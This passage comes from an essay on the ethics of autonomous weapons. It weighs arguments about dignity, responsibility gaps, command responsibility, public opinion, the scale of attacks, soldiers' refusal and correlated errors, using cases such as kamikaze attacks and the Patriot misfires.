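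Leveringhaus argues that the person who programs a weapon to attack enemy combatants makes a macro-choice, and the machine then makes a micro-choice of one combatant over another. He compares this with a mortar crew firing towards enemy positions. Nobody can say why the shell killed one soldier and not the man beside him, except that the first was in the wrong place. Leveringhaus sees no reason why a machine's sorting should offend dignity if chance does not. This seems right for the two sailors. If the munition had passed over one destroyer and hit the next because its outline was a closer match, the second crew would have been unlucky in much the same way as men under a barrage.

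The right-reasons argument has a different and odd implication for mines. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection would apply to an intelligent mine that could tell soldiers from civilians but not to an ordinary one, because only the intelligent mine chooses whom to kill. They do not conclude that armies should keep using ordinary mines, because sparing civilians matters more than the objection. That is sensible, but it suggests that the objection matters little when lives are at stake.

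Critics can also accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. Sparrow notes that many people are already uneasy about landmines and anonymous long-range killing, and their likeness to autonomous weapons may increase that unease. Leveringhaus thinks that either all these forms of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none does. That seems too stark, because a barrage could be somewhat disrespectful without being forbidden. Still, concerns about dignity aren't unique to autonomous weapons. Sharkey (2018), who opposes these weapons, agrees that others compromise dignity too. Because the concept is also ambiguous, Sharkey concludes that critics would be wiser not to rely on it alone.

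None of these arguments applies when a munition destroys an empty boat or an unattended radar, since nobody dies, though any danger to people nearby would still be a reason to object. Leveringhaus expects armies to aim autonomous weapons mostly at things a machine can identify reliably, such as tanks, submarines and radar stations, and he thinks philosophers who write only about robots that target people overlook much of what is being developed. But tanks and submarines have crews. The second sailor died because a weapon matched the outline of an object, and the people who launched it knew there would be men aboard. If the arguments about dignity work at all, they apply to him as fully as to an infantryman.

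### Arkin's case for weapons without fear or anger

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons could eventually behave better in war than people do. As Sparrow summarises his argument, robots feel no fear or anger, which often lead soldiers to commit crimes. They need not share human biases, and they can have better sensors and quickly combine information from many sources. They can also take risks that no commander could fairly ask of a person, such as waiting under fire until they are sure of a target. Arkin has proposed giving them an "ethical governor", software that would block attacks that break the rules. Heyns granted in 2013 that if machines could be made to comply with the law of war better than people do, there might be an obligation to use them.

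The duty to spare one's own soldiers supports the same conclusion. Strawser argued that commanders must not expose people to unnecessary lethal risk. He also developed the right-reasons objection with two other philosophers, and all three find the parallel argument for autonomous weapons compelling. In the case of the two sailors, if the munition would hit the ship just as reliably, sending a pilot means that one more man dies so that the sailor's killer can be a person. A remotely flown munition avoids that death and leaves the decision to a person, though its operator may still be in some danger and needs a working link.

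Heller, who makes the fullest attack on the critics, argues that they compare machines with a human soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does what he judges right, and that decades of psychology show no such soldier exists. Soldiers in combat are tired, frightened and short of time, and they rely on mental shortcuts that mislead them. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of those in Afghanistan. Compassion could not have prevented those deaths, because the soldiers did not know they were killing civilians. Many soldiers who do know kill anyway, and Heller cites a list of 20 conflicts in which more than 1,000 civilians a year were being killed deliberately.

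Heller applies the same test to the claim that killers should feel the weight of what they do. Most soldiers in a firefight are trying to survive and have no time to reflect on the value of life. Some people who kill remotely seem to feel very little, and Heller quotes one who compared it to a video game. He also does not think that victims would always prefer a human killer. A machine would not target them out of racial hatred, and if it aimed well they might die faster. People being bombed or shelled usually cannot tell whether a person or a machine selected them.

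Heller, following the engineer M. L. Cummings, would still have people certify beforehand that the target is lawful and that the weapon can reliably find it. People who program and launch weapons can usually take their time, away from the noise and fear of battle, so he expects them to judge better than a soldier or a supervisor who must approve a shot within seconds.

### Replies to Arkin and Heller

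Sparrow doubts that machines will be able to make all the distinctions they would need to, such as telling a rifle from a folded umbrella, or a soldier lying in ambush from one too badly wounded to move. Writing in 2016, he allowed that better computer vision might solve the first kind of problem, but the second requires an understanding of what people are doing and why. Referring doubtful cases to a human would sacrifice the weapon's main military advantages, which are speed and independence from radio links. It would also rely on the weapon to identify which cases were doubtful. But Sparrow accepts that the task is much easier in limited settings, such as anti-submarine warfare or attacks on air defences, and that machines might do better than people there.

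Sparrow also disputes the standard that Arkin and Heller use, which is whether machines would do better than real soldiers. He argues that nobody could excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other troops kill three. People can obey the rules, so it is reasonable to demand that they do, and a commander who sends a machine he expects to break them cannot excuse himself by saying that machines break them less often than soldiers on average. This argument is persuasive about deliberate and careless killing, but most of the deaths in Heller's estimates were mistakes, and some mistakes happen however careful people are.

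Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a thousand attacks on ships, careful pilots would sink four neutral ferries by mistake and munitions would sink one. Anyone who still insists on pilots must justify putting the enemy sailors' dignity above the lives of passengers on three more ferries. Heyns's concession suggests that he would not have insisted, and Purves and colleagues write that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override their objection. Only someone who holds that dignity can never be traded against lives must prefer the pilots, and Heller admits that this view can't be refuted, only accepted or rejected.

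But nobody has shown that the real numbers look like this. Heller's claim that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law better than people is a forecast. Part of his evidence is a Chinese system that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, with about 95 per cent accuracy, roughly as well as people do. He infers that machines could recognise uniforms, but uniforms in combat, unlike clothes in product photographs, may be muddy or partly hidden. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on the ethics of systematic killing, objects that favourable accounts of autonomous weapons too often rely on an idealised picture of them, which is the same fault Heller rightly criticises in idealised accounts of soldiers.

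Human anger can still shape an autonomous attack, because people load the target profile and choose the area. With such a weapon, a commander who wanted revenge for the *Awa Maru*, the Japanese relief ship that an American submarine sank, could have loaded a hospital ship's outline, and no pilot would have been there to balk at the red crosses. Heller answers that designers could build in rules against attacking protected targets, and Arkin suggests that changing those rules should require two people's authority. These safeguards would help in an army that wanted to obey the law, but an army that didn't could leave them out, and it would no longer have to find men willing to carry out the attack. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons also dehumanise the people who use them, since killing becomes an authorised routine that wears down moral restraint. That could well happen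 to launch crews, though Heller would point out that it already happens to some drone pilots.

### What the public thinks

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked them to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. In every country, people gave the least support to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. They were more willing to accept AI that picks out possible targets for air strikes or suggests ways to attack, and even more willing to accept uses that did not involve killing.

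Average support for even the least popular use fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.) The survey also asked whether people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, along with two similar statements. Those who agreed more strongly were less likely to accept the fully autonomous system, but their agreement barely predicted their views on military AI overall. Even for the autonomous system, believing that AI benefits society was a much better predictor of support (a standardised association of 0.74, against −0.17 for agreement with the three statements).

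These findings matter most for Sparrow, because his final argument depends on what people regard as disrespectful. They confirm that people distinguish killing without human oversight from other military uses of AI, but they don't show the general revulsion his argument requires, at least for a system described as defensive. Jungherr and colleagues think an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition, and their sample left out countries at war, including Ukraine. Respondents also rated how appropriate the system was, and someone might consider a weapon appropriate in an emergency but still think that being killed by it is degrading.

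The survey cannot settle whether Heyns, Asaro and the right-reasons argument are correct. If a person's dignity requires another person to consider his death, it does so even in countries where most people disagree. Leveringhaus also warns that disgust is an unreliable guide, since people recoil from harmless things and tolerate harmful ones. The respondents were not told how often the system, or soldiers in its place, would make mistakes. The same answer could therefore have come from someone who would accept the machine only if it killed fewer civilians and from someone who would reject it even then.

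## Responsibility and error when one decision covers many strikes

When an autonomous munition kills someone it should have spared, the people who launched it can say that they never chose that person. A responsibility gap is a wrongful harm for which no person is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote about such gaps in 2004, in relation to machines that learn. If autonomous weapons create these gaps, launching a hundred munitions at once might create several. The number of munitions also affects how many mistakes an army can make in one attack and how many people must agree to take part.

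### Sparrow's argument that nobody is responsible

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It does so for a reason, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners or to avenge other robots, and not because of a malfunction. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an artificial intelligence makes the decision.

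Sparrow assumes that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. Without such a person, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He argues that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why, and that war-crimes trials would be pointless if nobody were responsible. He allows for accidents, since his condition rules out only weapons for which it is typically impossible to find a responsible person. He thinks anti-personnel mines already break it, because nobody takes responsibility for who steps on them.

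The programmer is to blame if he was careless. But if he warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. A machine that learns may also act in ways its designers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming the designers for those actions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander looks like a better candidate for responsibility. An artillery officer accepts the risk that a shell will land off target and answers for the deaths if it does. Sparrow thinks the same rule works for an autonomous weapon that is merely hard to predict. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it. At some point, he would be punished for a decision he did not make.

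The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine. Sparrow argues that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that could move other people to sympathy, or to remorse if the offender turned out to be innocent. Nobody would feel sympathy or remorse over a robot left with unoiled gears. A robot that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person in danger.

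Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to be blamed. He concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the victims, who have nobody to hold responsible, or to the officer who is blamed for something he could not control.

The responsibility gap argument applies to fewer weapons than people often suppose. Sparrow had in mind machines that form and revise their own goals, and he wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like artillery. A Harpy that dives on a radar because it emits at a frequency the crew loaded is far from forming its own goals. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another, and the responsibility gap is an example.

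Sparrow also saw that a version of the problem arises when a person makes the final decision but relies on a computer to identify the target. The American Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado in 2003 were in that position. Horowitz points out that nobody was held personally accountable for the Patriot's failure that year, and asks why autonomous weapons should have to meet a higher standard.

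### Whether the commander can fairly take the blame

Many replies to Sparrow focus on the officer who ordered the launch. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), he had the relevant kind of control because he could have left the weapon switched off. He also knew it would act by itself, so he could foresee that it might make mistakes.

This is right but incomplete, because foreseeing that a weapon will sometimes go wrong is different from foreseeing a particular death. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even though he did not choose to hit anyone, because he took an unreasonable risk. If he was driving slowly and the child ran out from behind a van, most people would call it an accident. An officer who launches a badly tested munition over a town resembles the speeding driver. If he tested it, restricted the area and had good grounds to expect no civilians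 there, but one dies anyway, there may be no one to blame.

The comparison with child soldiers can also be used against Sparrow. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) discuss the children whom the Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed in central Africa. They hold that Joseph Kony, the group's leader, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is nearly competent to do it is negligent, and whoever does so is responsible for the result. On this view, an officer cannot escape blame by using a machine that is almost a moral agent.

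Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people, so nobody needs to find a single culprit. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) similarly holds that militaries assign responsibility through command, and that debates about a human operator's direct control miss this. It also describes machines as well suited to "risk acceptance". A machine may estimate a risk better than an officer can, but accepting a risk in the relevant sense means answering for the outcome, which only the officer can do.

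In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything an army does in a war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would partly answer Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, since that person would have consented. But agreeing to be punished does not make someone guilty, and the victims' relatives might feel that a volunteer had been punished instead of the person at fault.

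Horowitz writes that punishing commanders for malfunctions they did not cause is arguably unfair, but that the threat of punishment would give them a strong reason to use only weapons they trusted. He suggests borrowing from vicarious liability, the civil-law rule that makes employers pay for harm their employees do at work.

### Command responsibility in criminal law

Criminal courts require more than philosophers do before they blame someone. A commander who loads a hospital ship's outline into a munition and launches it commits the crime himself, even though a machine found the ship. The case is harder when the commander did not want the wrongful strike.

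Since the Second World War, courts have sometimes convicted commanders for crimes they did not order. An American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death in December 1945 because he had failed to control Japanese troops who massacred civilians in the Philippines. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, now makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

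The rule of command responsibility fits autonomous munitions badly because it presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, and a machine cannot form criminal intent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that knowing how the weapon worked does not establish that a commander "should have known" what it would do, because a system acting at machine speed may produce no warning before the harm happens. The time between the order and the strike also lets a commander deny knowing what the weapon would do.

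Prosecutors could try to charge the commander directly, but the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, so carelessness is not enough. This leaves a gap in the law for a reckless commander, even though he is plainly to blame morally. Governments could narrow the gap by making reckless use of an autonomous weapon an offence, and many armies can already punish negligence under their own military codes. The expert group in Geneva, the GGE on LAWS, took a cautious step in this direction in its draft of December 2025, which states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states must ensure individual accountability. It also calls for internal procedures to investigate incidents, but does not specify how careless somebody must be to deserve punishment.

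### An acceptable rate of error

Simpson and Müller think responsibility for a killer robot works much as it does for a bridge. An engineer must design the bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, an official must check the work, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If a 7-ton lorry breaks a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is responsible. If the bridge fails because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps the bridge away, perhaps nobody is, because making every bridge strong enough for such a flood would have used money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level".

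For some products, one failure does not show whether the product meets the standard. Suppose a regulator allows an anti-malaria drug to cause hallucinations in at most 1 patient in 1,000. To check whether the drug meets that limit, the regulator has to look at everyone who took it. The company may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates, even if it does not deserve blame for selling the drug. Simpson and Müller argue that, in the same way, it could be permissible to use weapons that kill, for example, one civilian for every hundred combatants. They accept that this creates a "blameworthiness gap", since some civilians would die through nobody's fault, but they deny that the gap makes the weapons wrong.

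They require that the weapons expose civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. An army may not protect its own soldiers by increasing the danger to enemy civilians.

But a lower average risk can still be unfair. Simpson and Müller test this with a population of 20 million, extending an example by the philosopher James Lenman.

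| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than Policy E, but only by making a million people five times less safe than they would be if nobody had acted. Policy G makes everyone safer, though some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller think a good autonomous weapon resembles Policy G, because the attacker's soldiers are no longer in danger and enemy civilians are in less danger than before. Policy H would be fairer, but they argue that no weapon can achieve this.

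The comparison only works if the army would fight the same war with or without the new weapons. Suppose pilots would carry out 100 strikes and hit the wrong target in 6 per cent of them. Munitions would hit the wrong target in only 3 per cent of strikes, but they are so easy to use that the army would carry out 300. That makes 6 mistaken strikes with pilots and 9 with munitions, so by Simpson and Müller's standard the more accurate weapon would be impermissible. They acknowledge that such weapons might make governments more willing to go to war, and they do not claim to have shown that using the weapons is right all things considered.

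### States can pay when nobody is guilty

A state can be responsible for a wrongful strike even if no individual committed a crime. The conduct of its armed forces counts as its own, so a court does not need to decide whether a person or a program picked the target. Governments accepted in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) that every internationally wrongful act of a state involving autonomous weapons entails that state's responsibility. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed going further, with "war torts" that would make states liable for serious harm their autonomous weapons cause.

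States have paid compensation for mistaken strikes before. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

Compensation gives families money and perhaps an official account of what happened, and it gives a government a reason to buy safer weapons. It does not meet Sparrow's demand that a person answer for the decision to take a life. A government may also be unwilling to pay while the war lasts or if it wins.

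### A guilty pilot whom nobody could punish

The kamikaze attack on the hospital ship *Comfort* shows that a person can be responsible for an attack and still be impossible to hold to account. The pilot very probably knew what he was diving at. If he did, he was fully to blame for the deaths of nurses and patients, but no court could try him because he died in the attack.

The pilot's death in the attack on the *Comfort* did not create a responsibility gap. Sparrow's test for responsibility is whether punishing someone makes sense, and punishing this pilot would have made sense until he hit the ship. The same is true of a gunman who shoots himself after a massacre. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls Sparrow's argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. That phrase could also describe the attack on the *Comfort*, which is a reason to ask separately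 whether anybody is to blame and whether anybody is left to punish.

Some of Sparrow's reasons for wanting a responsible person still apply to the pilot's case. The relatives of the dead knew that a man had attacked the ship, but they never learned why. The threat of punishment could not deter a pilot who expected to die if he succeeded. The Japanese navy promoted such men after their deaths and could have withheld promotion from one who hit a hospital ship, but only if it knew what he had hit and disapproved.

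Only the pilot's superiors could therefore be punished. If one of them had ordered the strike, he would have been as guilty as the pilot. If nobody had, the case against them would have been that they failed to prevent it, and attacks on two other American hospital ships that month might have warned them of the danger. But some commanders died before they could be tried. Matome Ugaki, who had sent the Ohka mission of March 1945, flew off on a suicide attack on the day Japan announced its surrender. Takijiro Onishi, who had formed the first kamikaze unit, killed himself the next day.

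The crew and commander who launch an autonomous munition are usually far from the explosion and survive it, so investigators who can reach them can ask what they knew. It is less certain what they are to blame for, and it may be unclear whether anybody did wrong. A kamikaze pilot's death is a problem for courts and for deterrence because he can no longer be punished. A remotely flown munition avoids both problems in principle, since its operator chose the target and survived, though an enemy that wanted to try him would still have to capture him.

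### Russell's argument about scale

A kamikaze attack by a hundred aircraft needed at least a hundred pilots. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that removing this requirement is the most dangerous thing about autonomous weapons. Programmers call a process scalable if it can be expanded by adding little besides hardware. Autonomous weapons are scalable because they don't each need a person to operate them, as rifles and remotely piloted drones do. A small group could therefore kill as many people as it could buy weapons for.

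Russell therefore regards cheap autonomous weapons designed to kill people as potential weapons of mass destruction. They could be more tempting to use than nuclear bombs, because they would leave buildings standing and could select victims by age, sex or ethnic group. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) make a similar point about AI misuse in general. They think AI could let a single motivated person do what used to take teams of experts.

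This argument applies even if the machines make no mistakes, because a weapon that always hits the kind of target its user described would be more dangerous in the hands of somebody who wanted a massacre.

Removing one limit on the number of attacks matters less if the attacker reaches another limit first. Japan may have had more willing kamikaze pilots than planes, in which case more volunteers would not have meant more attacks. Cost can also limit attacks, since the Harpy and related munitions are elaborate aircraft.

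Pilots may not be the scarcest resource even for small drones, which cost a few hundred dollars each. Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, or about 12,300 a day. Assuming each four-person crew flew ten a day, about 1,230 crews could use them all, which is fewer than 5,000 people. That is a small part of a large army, and factories, batteries and explosives might well run short first.

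The same calculation supports part of Russell's argument. Those crews could use 12,300 drones over a day, but they could fly only about 1,230 at once. Launching them all at once would take ten times as many crews, while autonomous munitions would need only enough people to prepare them. Needing a pilot for each weapon limits the size of a sudden attack much more than the total over a year. It also limits small groups more than armies, since a militia with money might find it easier to obtain 10,000 drones than 10,000 trained and obedient pilots.

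Defences are another obstacle. Russell helped to make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones murder students and politicians. Paul Scharre replied in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2017 that something as simple as chicken wire could stop such drones, and that governments had no reason to mass-produce them for killing civilians. Since then, both armies in Ukraine have hung nets over roads to protect vehicles. But people with warning and materials can protect a road or a barracks more easily than a city whose inhabitants have to go outside. Jamming also does little against a munition that needs no radio link.

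Defenders can also automate. A ship in 1945 needed gunners for every gun, but a modern close-in gun can fire by itself. Which side gains more will depend on how much an interceptor costs compared with the munition it destroys. Russell's argument is therefore persuasive about what autonomy removes, but much less conclusive about how large an attack anyone could carry out.

### Refusing and turning back

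People needed to carry out an attack may also refuse to take part. In March 1968, at My Lai in Vietnam, several American soldiers refused to shoot villagers. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of civilians and had the civilians flown to safety. Other soldiers in the company still killed several hundred people.

The kamikaze units are poor evidence that refusal restrains an army, since researchers know of no documented case of a pilot openly defying his orders. When an attack needs a hundred people, each of them can refuse, but an army can train, frighten or select them so that hardly any do.

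Suppose each of a hundred pilots has a 2 per cent chance of refusing an order to attack a refugee camp, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent, but on average 98 would still attack. A refusal protects many people only if it does more than remove one aircraft, for example if the pilot who refuses warns the victims, tells a journalist or makes the others hesitate. Commanders know this, which may be why some prefer not to give orders they expect people to resist.

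With a hundred autonomous munitions, perhaps five people load and launch them. If each has the same 2 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that anyone refuses falls to about 10 per cent. But one of the five might have more power than one pilot in a hundred, since a technician who refused to load the target profile could stop the whole attack, at least until the commander replaced him. Simpson and Müller, who defend autonomous weapons, acknowledge that concentrating so much power in their owners' hands undermines efforts to encourage soldiers to refuse to fight in unjust wars.

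Soldiers can also do harm by refusing to defend people who need protection. But a government resisting an invasion can usually find people willing to fight, so losing refusal as a check probably matters most when decent people would reject the order.

### Errors that happen together

Errors in a large attack with autonomous munitions can also follow a different pattern from errors in an attack by separate pilots. Suppose a commander launches 100 munitions, each with a 5 per cent chance of hitting a wrong target. If their errors are independent, for example because each munition misidentifies a different shadow or shape, the expected number of mistakes is 100 × 0.05 = 5. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically falls from that average, is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2.

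Now suppose the munitions all run the same software, which has a fault that appears only in a certain kind of haze. The haze occurs on 5 per cent of days, when all 100 munitions hit wrong targets, and on other days none do. The expected number of wrong strikes is still 5 (0.05 × 100), but the standard deviation is 100 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 21.8.

| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
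| Expected mistakes | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 21.8 |
| Chance of no mistakes | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance of 10 or more | 2.8% | 5% |
| Chance of 20 or more | About 1 in 10 million | 5% |

The two attacks carry different risks, which a commander would miss by looking only at the average. If errors are independent, a few strikes will almost certainly go wrong, but almost certainly fewer than twenty. With the shared fault, the attack will probably go perfectly, but there is a one in twenty chance of a catastrophe.

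It is debatable whether the catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many attacks. Each victim loses as much either way, but a hundred wrong strikes in an hour could overwhelm hospitals or convince a neutral country that the attack was deliberate. Horowitz warns that the algorithms of opposing armies might also react to each other unpredictably, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. He also observes that software's reliability can make it fragile, since it may fail in conditions its programmers did not expect.

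Shared faults are easy to miss in testing. A trial of 1,000 munitions on one clear day would not reveal a fault that appears only in haze. If the fault appears on one day in twenty, tests on ten randomly chosen days would miss it about 60 per cent of the time, and reducing that chance below 5 per cent would take 59 days of tests. Simpson and Müller's tolerance level would have to account for this, because a weapon could meet a 5 per cent standard on average and still carry a small chance that every strike hits a wrong target.

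If the commander launches in stages, sending ten munitions, checking what they hit, and sending the other ninety only if the first ten hit the right targets, the shared fault causes at most ten mistakes, and the expected number drops from 5 to 0.5. This assumes that he can see the results and that the haze does not arrive between the two launches. Checking would also give him the warning that command responsibility depends on, so he could hardly claim ignorance if he went ahead after ten bad strikes. If errors were independent, he would learn much less about the next ninety from the first ten.

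A limit on the number of engagements per decision would have a similar effect. The Geneva draft of December 2025 included such a limit among its suggested measures. In a statement on 1 September 2026, Bonnie Docherty urged governments to keep it (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The limit caps the damage from an undiscovered fault, so even someone who sees no loss of dignity in a machine choosing targets has reason to support it.

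Human pilots' errors are also correlated. The kamikaze pilots shared the same short training and often the same trouble recognising ships, and bad intelligence could mislead a whole formation. If the errors of any two of the hundred pilots have a correlation of just 0.1, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the standard deviation rises from 2.2 to about 7.2.

Munitions seldom all fail together, because they fly over different ground and approach their targets from different angles. Identical software probably still produces more closely linked errors than similar training does, but nobody has published figures showing how large the difference is. The Patriot offers some evidence, because ten days after the Tornado was lost, Patriot missiles shot down an American navy jet that the system had misclassified as an incoming missile, killing its pilot.

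One advantage of shared software is that engineers who find a fault can correct it in every munition before the next attack. Retraining a hundred pilots takes longer and gives less consistent results. Kamikaze units had particular difficulty learning from mistakes, because pilots who hit the wrong ships died and could not report what had gone wrong.
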